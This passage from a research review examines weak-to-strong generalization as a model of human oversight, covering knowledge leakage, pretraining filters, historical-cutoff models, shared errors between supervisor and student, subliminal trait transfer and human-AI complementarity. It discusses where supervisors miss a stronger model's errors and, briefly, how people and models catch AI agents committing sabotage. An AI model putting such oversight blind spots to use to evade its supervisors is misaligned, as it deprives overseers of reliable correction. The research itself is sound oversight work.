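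*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has the same limitation when used as a model of human oversight. Its method applies RLVR to a small model, measures which choices the training made more or less likely, and uses those changes to train a stronger model. This raised one student, Qwen3-1.7B, from 48.3% to 58.3% on a mathematics competition. The supervisor was weaker than the student, but its guidance came from a program that had the correct answers.

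A closer test of human oversight would use a judgment related to a skill the model learned by trial and error, but not itself rewarded in training. For example, a model that has learned this way to write programs that pass their tests may also have learned to recognize security flaws that the tests don't cover. Experimenters could plant such flaws, train the model on a weak supervisor's verdicts about them, and compare its accuracy after training with its zero-shot accuracy. The pretraining data would still include people discussing security flaws, but perhaps not in programs as complicated as the model's own.

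## Withholding the target knowledge from the strong model

To rule out leakage, an experimenter needs a student that has an ability but was never trained on people's answers. This is hard because models learn their abilities mostly from the same text that contains the answers. The experimenter has to delete enough of that text that the student can't recall what people wrote, without also removing the ability that the weak labels are meant to draw out.

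### Pictures without labels

Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by using pictures. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that is right on 56.6% of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The students were two DINO models, which had learned visual features from pictures without any class labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 pictures, and the team trained a linear probe on each student's features to predict those labels. They tested the probes on another 10,000 pictures.

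The student called ResNet-50 reached 60.7%, compared with 63.7% for a probe trained on correct labels:

PGR = (60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 0.58

The stronger student, ViT-B/8, reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. It classified more pictures correctly than the other student, but its PGR was only about 0.42 because the gap it had to close was more than twice as wide. An untrained probe can only guess, so the weak labels clearly contributed something. Their contribution is less certain in the language experiments.

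The students outperformed their supervisor on a task nobody had demonstrated to them. But ImageNet's classes are easy for people because they mostly differ visibly, and a model that learns what pictures look like will probably separate many of them on its own. The difference between a sound proof and one with a subtle gap may stand out much less clearly in a model's features. DINO also learned from pictures without any text, so it had no human opinions to imitate, and the experiment can't show whether a student would still learn the truth if it could simulate people instead.

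### Filtering out a subject

The most direct equivalent for a language model is to delete a subject from its pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of openly released models. Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, about 8% of pretraining documents. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

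To check that the knowledge was missing, the team used a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, so a model can score well above chance without the knowledge. The team therefore discarded questions that other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone. In another version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Filtering did not reduce their abilities in unrelated subjects.

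In a weak-to-strong experiment, such thorough removal is a drawback. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that would stay ignorant even if someone finetuned them, and theirs substantially resisted relearning through 10,000 training steps on text about the deleted subject. A strong student, however, has to become good at the task after brief finetuning on correct labels. If 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on the subject did not restore the ability, a few thousand yes-or-no labels are unlikely to. If the supervisor scores 60% and filtering lowers the student's ceiling from 90% to 62%, the experiment has only a two-point gap to work with. If the ceiling falls below 60%, the student is weaker than its supervisor at this task.

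In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a finer filter that deleted individual medical tokens and kept the surrounding text, including related biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text equally well. The effect of filtering grew with model size, so larger models showed no sign of inferring the missing medicine from the biology in their training data.

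When Rathi and Radford deleted whole documents instead, the filter was much less effective: an unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth of the compute to match the filtered one. Models evidently learn a lot from passing mentions. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short phrases in English documents. Removing the documents devoted to the answers therefore doesn't establish that the answers are absent, so an experimenter also has to test the model.

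Both teams removed the facts of a subject along with the conclusions people had drawn from them. When O'Brien and colleagues put the abstract of a relevant paper in the prompt, their filtered models could answer questions about it well, so the models could still use facts that the filter had removed. This suggests that weak-to-strong experiments could use a narrower filter that deletes statements of the conclusion but leaves in the evidence for it.

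The theory of Yao and colleagues gives a reason to expect this to work better. In it, pretraining helps only if the main pattern in the data is strong enough to detect and close enough to the truth. Deleting answers does no harm as long as the remaining text preserves this pattern, but deleting the evidence as well could weaken the pattern until the student does no better than one without pretraining.

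### Stopping at a date

A historical cutoff is one way to separate evidence from conclusions, because text from before a discovery may contain evidence for it but not the discovery itself. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes a test of this kind in which the model also receives observations from before relativity and constraints that a consistent theory must satisfy.

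The same idea could be used in a weak-to-strong experiment. A small and a large model would have the same training cutoff, the small one would label scientific claims as true or false, and the correct answers would come from present-day knowledge.

Researchers have built several models with historical cutoffs. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has seven billion parameters. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese and mentions families of models with yearly cutoffs, which finance researchers use to keep knowledge of later events out of their forecasts.

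Later text is difficult to keep out because old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, and some documents are misdated. An early version of Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the current version has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900, another such model, includes some data from after 1900.

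A common check measures how well a model predicts descriptions of dated events, using the number of bits it would need to encode each byte of text. Luo and colleagues did this for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models with historical cutoffs needed more bits for events after their cutoff, while the modern model Llama 3.1 showed little change across the period. *Lüshi-1840* stresses the need for such a control model, because later events might be harder to predict for other reasons. The check works on averages, so it could miss a leak of the one answer an experiment depends on. Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly what each event was and when it happened.

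Finetuning can bring back modern knowledge. Luo and colleagues therefore restricted the answers in their finetuning data to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and converse with it, which they acknowledge made its behavior less true to its period. A modern supervisor's labels would carry the same risk, so the weak supervisor needs the same cutoff as the student.

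The models also lose general ability. Luo and colleagues compared several of them with two ordinary models on science questions (ARC) and common-sense questions (HellaSwag). Random guessing scores about 25% on each.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
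| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Some of this loss has little to do with the answers that the cutoff removed. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation. The difference between the two models shrank by about half when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Much of the remaining difference may come from badly transcribed books. With equal computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts performed only 30% as well as models trained on human transcriptions. A historical student could therefore fail because of poor transcriptions, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that weak supervision fails without leakage.

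Levine and colleagues also tested the models on Python programming, which no text from before 1931 demonstrates. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. Their correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, a model replaced a plus sign with a minus sign to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. The models improved slowly with size, but at this level they have little skill for a weak supervisor to draw out.

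Disguising an answer is much easier than training a new model without it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model with 20 billion parameters five scientific episodes, three historical and two constructed. For each, the model had to pick which of two candidate explanations was a reinterpretation. It was right 87% of the time when the episodes kept their real names and 48% when they had new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Only special relativity remained recognizable under new names, because of its formula. The test had just 60 trials per condition, but it suggests that much of the apparent ability was recall. Renaming would be a quick way to check a proposed weak-to-strong task for leakage, but if the strong model can no longer do the task after renaming, the task is useless for the experiment.

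### Suppressing what a model has learned

Unlearning trains a finished model to lose selected knowledge. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject no longer produces internal features resembling the original ones. This lowered scores on the subject about as much as filtering did. But after finetuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained the knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. Rathi and Radford cite many other studies in which a few steps of finetuning undid unlearning.

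An unlearned student keeps its ability, but it also keeps the answers. Weak-to-strong training is a form of finetuning, so it could bring back what the student once read even if the labels taught it nothing. To detect this, an experimenter could finetune a second copy on unrelated text and see whether it improves as much. Rathi and Radford also cite a method that makes the removal last by training a new model from scratch on an unlearned model's outputs. The new model can match one that never saw the unwanted text, but it would presumably also have a filtered model's low ceiling.

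### Invented and inferred knowledge

If experimenters invent the knowledge, they can be sure that no one has written about it. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained models with GPT-2's architecture on arithmetic without zero, then gave them problems that required zero. The models had difficulty arriving at the concept, though pretraining on ordinary language helped. Some of that help may be leakage, since ordinary language has words for zero. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* suggests a larger version, in which a model has to find simple theories in artificial worlds with hidden laws.

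Invented text can also contradict the truth, which would recreate the case of a harmful drug that every document describes as safe. Hoping to suppress dangerous knowledge further, O'Brien and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite biology papers with false information and added the results to the last stage of pretraining. This did not work, and finetuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspected that the documents had made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit patterns in the test, and that falsehoods written one document at a time had not formed a coherent belief. An experimenter who wants the pretraining data to support a mistaken view would probably have to derive all the documents from one consistent set of false facts.

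*Connecting the Dots* (2024) comes closest to giving a student latent knowledge on purpose. In one experiment, a model learned only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. It could then state that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without examples or written-out reasoning. Models that had seen only individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Others that had seen input-output pairs could define the function linking them.

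In these experiments, the researchers keep the answer out of the training documents, yet the model can still produce it. They could check whether the answer could have come from elsewhere by training a control model on the same documents without the evidence. However, the conclusions are simple, and the model's earlier training had already included a great deal of text about Paris. A superhuman skill would require many inferences that build on one another.

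To turn this into a weak-to-strong test, an experimenter could scatter evidence for many invented facts across a student's training documents and give a smaller supervisor only part of that evidence. The supervisor would label statements about those facts, and the student would train on the labels. The documents could also include fictional people's mistaken opinions that match the supervisor's errors. Unlike DINO, the student would then have both a human answer to copy and a true answer to infer.

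### Answers that a program can check

Experimenters could also leave the pretraining data alone and pick tasks where models already surpass most people and a program can check the answers. A chess engine can identify a strong move that few players would find, and a proof assistant can verify every step of a formal proof. Experimenters would use these checks only to score the student, never to train it.

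Using tasks with checkable answers does not remove leakage. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports weak-to-strong experiments on science questions, mathematics and chess puzzles. In mathematics, a supervisor that solved only 4.3% of the test problems raised an eight-billion-parameter student's score from 18.9% to 26.0%, close to the 27.4% it reached with correct answers. But the student was a Qwen model, and Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics.

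On five sets of multiple-choice questions, the supervisor averaged 52.6% and the largest student 79.4% before any finetuning, with a ceiling of 87.0%. That student would have had a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) ≈ 0.78 without seeing any weak labels. The chess puzzles were a purer test in this respect, because every model scored 0% on them before finetuning. However, finetuning may have taught the students the skill, or just the answer format.

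Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a method that would be hard to use with human supervisors. It trains a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal features which of the supervisor's labels are correct, then finetunes the student only on the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. About 95% of the chess labels kept this way were correct. But training the network required correct labels, which for chess came from the same kind of puzzles. The network transferred to new question sets in the same format but did worse when the format changed.

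Formal mathematics would let experimenters grade a student beyond the level of any human judge. They could train the student on weak labels to predict whether conjectures are true, then score it on the ones that someone later formally proves or disproves. These conjectures would probably be easier than the rest, so the score might overstate the student's ability. People would still have to confirm that each formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Since developers also use proof checkers to train models, the experimenters would need a student that had not already been trained on the task.

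Chess allows experimenters to control the pretraining data and still check the answers. Game records often include the players' ratings, so an experimenter could pretrain a student only on games between weak players, then use an engine to measure whether it had learned to find better moves than those players usually made. If it had, the experimenter could test weak labels on an ability that the pretraining data rarely displayed.

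## Supervisor and student trained on the same data

Controlling a student model's training data does not make the student independent of its supervisor if the supervisor was trained on the same text. In the 2023 experiments, both models came from the GPT-4 family, so they shared a developer and presumably much of their design and pretraining data. A human supervisor shares neither architecture nor training process with the student, although the student has learned from human writing.

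Training the supervisor and student on the same data could make experiments with small models too optimistic in some respects and too pessimistic in others. Suppose a small model labels replies as polite or rude. A student that learned from the same text probably separates polite from rude replies in a similar way, so a few labels may be enough to indicate which distinction the supervisor is making. If a person and a model classify replies differently, the experiments will be too optimistic. But if both models classify sarcastic replies as polite, the supervisor's labels won't correct the student's mistake. A person who recognizes sarcasm would have corrected it, so in this respect the experiments will be too pessimistic.

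### Agreement and shared errors

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. How often both are wrong is therefore a better sign of a shared blind spot than how often they agree. The table shows two models that each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 80% |
| Only one right | 32% | 0% |
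| Both wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Same answer | 68% | 100% |

If two models each answer 80% of questions correctly and one supervises the other, the supervisor mislabels 20% of the questions. If their errors are independent, the student can already answer four-fifths of those correctly, which gives it a basis for rejecting the wrong labels. The student has no such basis if their errors are identical, because its own answers match the wrong labels.

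On multiple-choice questions, Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency counts two models as consistent even when they give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that treats different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account:

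CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability, averaged over all questions, that the two models give the same answer when each picks one at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability calculated as if each model gave the correct option its average probability of being right and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.

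If both models are 80% accurate on four-option questions and always answer with certainty, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.65. If they also fail on the same questions but always choose different wrong answers, observed agreement is 0.80, so CAPA is about 0.42, while error consistency is 1. For yes-or-no questions answered with certainty, the two measures are identical.

CAPA can understate how similar two models are when they are unsure. If a model gives the correct answer to every yes-or-no question a probability of 60%, two copies of it have a CAPA of 0. A low value can therefore come from uncertainty as well as from differences in knowledge. Goel and colleagues report that other similarity measures gave the same overall trends, but with more noise.

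### Similarity and the student's gain

Goel and colleagues tested whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts weak-to-strong gains. They paired each of four supervisors (one to three billion parameters) with each of three students (seven to nine billion) on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. They measured each pair's similarity with CAPA before weak-to-strong training, which used the confidence loss. The more similar the two models were, the less the student's accuracy improved (r = −0.85).

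Much of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy. A student that starts far below its supervisor has more to gain, and its answers will probably differ more. When the team controlled for the accuracy gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation. This was still statistically significant but doesn't show that dissimilarity causes the gain. Goel and colleagues note that testing this would require making a model less similar without making it less capable, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

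On average, the students scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% afterward. Their supervisors scored 79.2% and the strong ceiling was 86.3%, so PGR was about 0.46. But the ceiling model was wrong on some questions that the supervisor answered correctly. A student that answered correctly whenever either model did would score 89.2%. The students recovered only a third of the gap between their supervisors' score and that figure.

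The students learned some of what only the supervisor knew. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the trained students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this entirely to the supervisor's knowledge, which probably overstates its contribution. A ceiling model trained a second time would also get some of these questions right, because two training runs rarely give the same answer to every borderline question.

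Knowledge that the supervisor has and the student lacks could matter more when the supervisors are human. People know things that a model may not, such as what they wanted when they asked for a program. A student that combined its own knowledge with theirs could exceed the usual ceiling and have a PGR above 1.

### Why a difference between the models can help

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why dissimilar pairs do better. In its example, the task is to identify a car's brand from a photograph, and the supervisor relies on the car's shape while the student relies on the logo. Because the supervisor learned from imperfect labels, it associates some shapes with the wrong brands. The resulting mistakes depend systematically on shape but are almost unrelated to the logo, so the student can average them out as it would random labeling errors.

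The theory applies to tasks where the answer is a number and finetuning trains a linear layer on fixed features. It divides a model's error into bias and variance. Variance is the part that would change if noise had affected the supervisor's training labels differently, and bias is the part that would stay the same. When the features have a normal distribution,

student's variance / supervisor's variance = s + (d / N) × (1 − s)

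Here s is the share of the supervisor's feature dimensions that overlap with the student's, d is the number of dimensions the student uses, and N is the number of weak labels. The student inherits all of the supervisor's variance in the overlap, however many labels it receives, but the variance it inherits outside the overlap falls toward zero as N grows.

In the team's simulations, the supervisor used 200 dimensions and the student 100. If there are 10,000 weak labels and the overlap is 10 dimensions, s is 0.05 and the student has about 6% of its supervisor's variance. If the overlap is 90 instead, the student has about 46%. When bias is negligible, PGR is at least 0.94 in the first example and 0.54 in the second.

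Experiments with image models mostly fit the theory. In one, five ResNet image networks supervised a model called CLIP at guessing people's ages from photographs. PGR tended to be higher for the three supervisors whose features overlapped less with CLIP's (about 58% overlap, compared with 86% for the other two). However, those three also used more dimensions than CLIP, which should also raise PGR under the theory. A test on colored handwritten digits separated the two factors better, because all four supervisors used a similar number of dimensions (117 to 128). PGR was higher for the pair with about 1.5% overlap than for the pair with 5% to 6%. On both datasets, adding noise to the correct labels raised PGR, as expected if students mainly remove noise.

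The theory is less encouraging about the human mistakes that matter most. A rater who consistently trusts assertive text has a bias that retraining on different examples would not remove. Dong and colleagues prove only that the student's bias is at most the supervisor's plus a small term for the student's own limitations, so a student could inherit all of the supervisor's bias. In simulations where noise no longer outweighed bias, students sometimes failed to beat their supervisors. The theory also assumes that both models can represent the task almost perfectly, so it leaves out any way that shared representations help the student understand the labels.

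A person's different architecture also doesn't guarantee a small overlap, because the student's features may already encode human judgments. A student could disagree with people on many questions before training, and so have a low CAPA with them, but still learn to copy their mistakes from their labels. The correlation that Goel and colleagues found between dissimilarity and gain may therefore not hold for human supervisors.

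### Errors that models from different developers share

Models make many of the same mistakes even when different companies built them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where questions have four options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

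Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company has announced any connection between the models. An undisclosed connection could make two models seem more independent than they are.

On Helm, agreement on wrong answers depended more on the models' accuracy than on whether they shared a developer. Sharing a developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation raised it by about 13.5. Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes among 130 models on two benchmarks, even though they compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. A preliminary analysis suggested that harder questions explain little of this trend and that switching to a different architecture may not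 do much to reduce it.

A very small supervisor should therefore share fewer errors with a strong student than a supervisor close to the student's level would. As researchers use more capable supervisors, shared blind spots account for more of what limits the student. This trend may not hold for human supervisors. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' responses resembled one another much more than people's responses did. A group of human labelers could then catch mistakes that a group of models would all miss, unless the task is too hard for all of the labelers.

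A supervisor that grades the student's answers can also miss errors that it shares with the student. Goel and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-72B to grade answers without an answer key. It accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). Across nine graders, models more similar to the grader received higher scores, even after the team controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated less accurate models, especially those from the grader's own developer, because the graders accepted wrong answers that matched their own. An experiment in which a small model grades a student from its own family may therefore underestimate how many of the student's mistakes an equally accurate person would catch.

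### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A supervisor's outputs can sometimes affect a student in ways unrelated to their apparent content. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters instruct a model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers, then finetune a student on the rest without the instruction. In some cases, the student then answers "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

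If weak labels carried traits in this way, a small-model supervisor could influence its student in a way that a human could not, since people and models share no weights. The student's score might then partly reflect habits it picked up from its supervisor rather than what it learned about the task, which could raise or lower PGR depending on the habit.

The effect appears fragile, at least in models whose weights are public. Nief and colleagues mostly finetuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B named a wolf 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers generated by a model that favored wolves, the share rose to 50.4% with a medium-sized add-on but only 10.3% with the largest. When the team removed the standard system prompt (the background instructions at the start of a conversation) during testing, the share stayed at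 about 13% or less. When they finetuned the whole model, the effect disappeared. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect more consistently in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's finetuning service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same limits apply.

One proposed explanation is that some tokens are entangled within a model, so making one more likely also makes certain unrelated ones more likely. These links should be specific to a model and others closely related to it. If so, the risk is small in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment, where the supervisor and student differ in size and therefore in weights. The risk is greater when an experimenter creates the supervisor from a copy of the student, such as by prompting it to act as a careless human rater. Using a different base model for the rater,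 or finetuning the whole student, would help rule out this effect.

### What pairs from different families can control for

Choosing a supervisor and student from different developers removes the effects of shared weights and reduces those of a shared architecture or training recipe, but much of the error correlation remains. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the Hugging Face models, two otherwise average models from different companies with different base architectures still chose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with about 54% for models with the same company and architecture. Chance agreement is 13%, so switching families removes only about a third of the agreement above chance.

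Much of the rest may come from similar web text, though the leaderboard data can't separate this from other causes, such as training one company's model on another's outputs. The cause matters for the comparison with people because someone who has read the same text may share an error that models learned from seeing it in many places, but may not share one that arises because predicting text favors certain shortcuts.

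A good test would pair one student with several supervisors, some from its own model family and some from others, all equally accurate on the task. Comparing only one same-family pair with one cross-family pair would reveal little, because the supervisors would probably also differ in accuracy. Researchers would measure how many errors each supervisor shares with the student before training, then compare PGRs. If cross-family supervisors produce higher PGRs only to the extent that they share fewer errors with the student, shared blind spots are probably the reason. If they produce lower PGRs despite sharing fewer errors, the student may be having more trouble working out what their labels mean.

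Experimenters could also vary error overlap without changing the supervisor's model family. They could make two copies of a correctly labeled dataset and add the same number of wrong labels to each, in one copy on questions the student gets wrong before training and in the other on questions it gets right. This would test the causal claim that Goel and colleagues could not test, although the planted mistakes might be easier or harder to learn than those a real supervisor makes.

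Varying the text itself requires models pretrained on deliberately different data. A model trained on old books, such as Talkie, could supervise a student trained on the modern web, for example on questions of grammar or logic that do not depend on the period. The two would share far less text than most pairs of current models, but both would still have learned by predicting human writing, unlike a human supervisor.

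## Uniformly weaker supervisors and unevenly skilled humans

A small model is usually worse than a larger one from the same series at nearly everything, so the larger model can correctly answer most of the questions the small one can. A person is worse than an advanced model at some things and better at others. Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore differ in how often they are right when the model they supervise is wrong.

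### What a PGR of 1 can leave out

Suppose a strong model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and its supervisor gets 70 right. Their abilities are nested if the strong model also gets all 70 of those right, and uneven if it misses 8 of them.

| | Nested | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 62 |
| Only the strong model right | 20 | 28 |
| Only the supervisor right | 0 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |
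| At least one right | 90 | 98 |

The strong ceiling is 90 in both cases, so a student that scores 90 has a PGR of 1. If abilities are nested, the supervisor had nothing to add, but if they are uneven, the supervisor and the strong model together know 98 of the answers, and the student has lost 8 points that the supervisor could have supplied. A gap like this doesn't require any special human talent, since a supervisor whose errors were unrelated to the strong model's would be right on about 7 of the model's 10 misses.

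Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". That is the right target if the supervisor only has to draw out the student's knowledge. If the supervisor can also answer questions the student can't, a better target is the number of questions that at least one of them gets right. This raises the ceiling from 90 to 98, so the student has recovered (90 − 70) / (98 − 70), or about 0.71, of the gap.

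Better training may not be enough to recover the rest. The ceiling model learned from correct labels, which should teach any general pattern at least as well as the supervisor's labels. The 8 answers it still misses may depend on details of particular questions, in which case labels on other questions wouldn't help. Developers would then need a person to judge those questions directly, even after training.

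### When overruling the supervisor is costly

With nested abilities, the strong model and its supervisor disagree on 20 questions, and the strong model is right every time, so it loses nothing by always trusting its own answer. With uneven abilities, they disagree on 36 questions, and the supervisor is right on 8 of them. A strong model that always trusts itself still scores 90, but it ignores those 8 correct labels. The confidence loss encourages the model to trust itself because it trains the model partly on its own answers.

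This difference can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method always overrules the supervisor and scores 90. Another defers on 10 of the disagreements because they concern a subject the supervisor knows well. With uneven abilities, those 10 might include all 8 that only the supervisor got right, and the second method would score 90 + 8 − 2 = 96. With nested abilities, each of the 10 deferrals would replace a right answer with a wrong one, and it would score 80. A researcher who tested both methods with a nested supervisor would therefore choose the one that does worse with a human.

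In real pairs of models, the stronger model can know almost everything its supervisor knows, but not all of it. In Goel and colleagues' experiments, a method that ignored what only the supervisor knew would have lost at most 2.9 points.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Supervisors' abilities are nested when all questions can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty and each supervisor can answer every question up to a certain level. Burns and colleagues tried three difficulty scales when they tested how well training on easy questions carries over to harder ones.

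The chess puzzle ratings came from a website that treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the puzzle and a person. A puzzle's rating rises when people fail to solve it. The ratings reflect how hard the puzzles are for people, but they are an imperfect measure of the task given to the models, because they cover a puzzle's whole sequence of moves and the models had to find only the first.

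The language datasets had no difficulty ratings, so the team defined an item's difficulty as the size of the smallest model that gets it right consistently. If the smallest of four models answers correctly, the next one fails and the two largest succeed, the item gets the third model's size as its difficulty. This definition effectively assumes that larger models can do everything smaller ones can, so it treats the smallest model's correct answer as an accident even though a larger model got the item wrong.

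The team also asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned many of these comparisons into difficulty ratings. The ratings matched human difficulty levels fairly well on competition mathematics, but matched small models' confidence poorly on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although these may be easier for small models because they provide more context.

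In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) compared six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, with one based on models' errors. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, so a question that is hard by one measure is often easy by another. But Llama 2, the model they tested most, was less accurate on harder questions whichever measure of difficulty they used. Questions that are harder for people therefore tend to be harder for models too, which makes their abilities partly nested.

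They then trained models on easy questions only and tested them on hard ones. Their score resembles PGR but starts from the strong model's zero-shot accuracy instead of a weak supervisor's:

supervision gap recovered = (trained on easy − zero-shot) / (trained on hard − zero-shot)

If a model scores 60% on hard questions without training, 74% after training on easy questions and 80% after training on hard ones, the easy questions have produced 14 of the 20 points gained from the hard ones, or 70% of the gap. In the main experiments, models recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, often from ten or fewer examples in a prompt. They recovered less when the training questions were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, they recovered 74% of the gap with training questions from eighth grade and 57% with questions from third grade.

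These results support collecting labels from unevenly skilled people only on questions where those people are reliable. Hase and colleagues found that easy questions with 10% wrong labels could train a model better than hard questions with 20% wrong labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) used a similar design in mathematics, providing solutions for the three easier levels of competition problems and only the questions for the two harder levels. Developers need to know where people are reliable, and the weak correlations between measures of difficulty suggest that they can't learn this from any single difficulty rating.

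The size of the effect is also in dispute. In the 2023 experiments, training on easy chess puzzles didn't help with the hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) cites other research in which hard training data worked better than easy data, and criticizes earlier studies for dividing questions only roughly into easy and hard. It uses finer levels but calculates them purely from models' behavior, so its results are less relevant to human supervisors, who can label what is easy for people. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that Llama 2 may have seen their test questions in pretraining.

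### How much people add to current models

Researchers studying human-AI complementarity directly measure how often people are right where a model is wrong. They hope to combine people and models into a better overseer than either alone, a goal that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also sets out.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe or a model was being deceptive. For each item, they compared the most common answer among about three people with the answer from Anthropic's model Sonnet.

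| | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5% |
| Only the people right | 12.7% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items and the people on 62.5%, but at least one of the two was right on 78.0%. In a subset of the data, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, while people's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with each model's. Adding a person to either model therefore helped more than adding the other model.

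The 12.7% probably overstates how often people know something a strong model doesn't. The team chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, which leaves people more errors to correct. Some of the people's correct answers must also be luck, since guessing at random would correct about half of a model's mistakes on yes-or-no questions. And people were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet missed, far below their overall accuracy, so many of the same items were hard for both.

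When the model is much better overall, people add less. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and a majority vote of untrained raters scored 49.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items. The raters trailed the model on seven of eight tasks, by 7 to 32 points, and led on the eighth by one question out of 60. By task averages, these raters look much like a small model, though the team notes that experts might not.

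The differences are clearer within tasks. Xu and colleagues found that when people and the model disagreed, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the model noticed technical threats. In records of AI agents that might be committing sabotage, people caught signs familiar from everyday fraud, and the model caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. A task's overall accuracy doesn't show this pattern, but a weak-to-strong method would need to learn it to predict when the supervisor is reliable.

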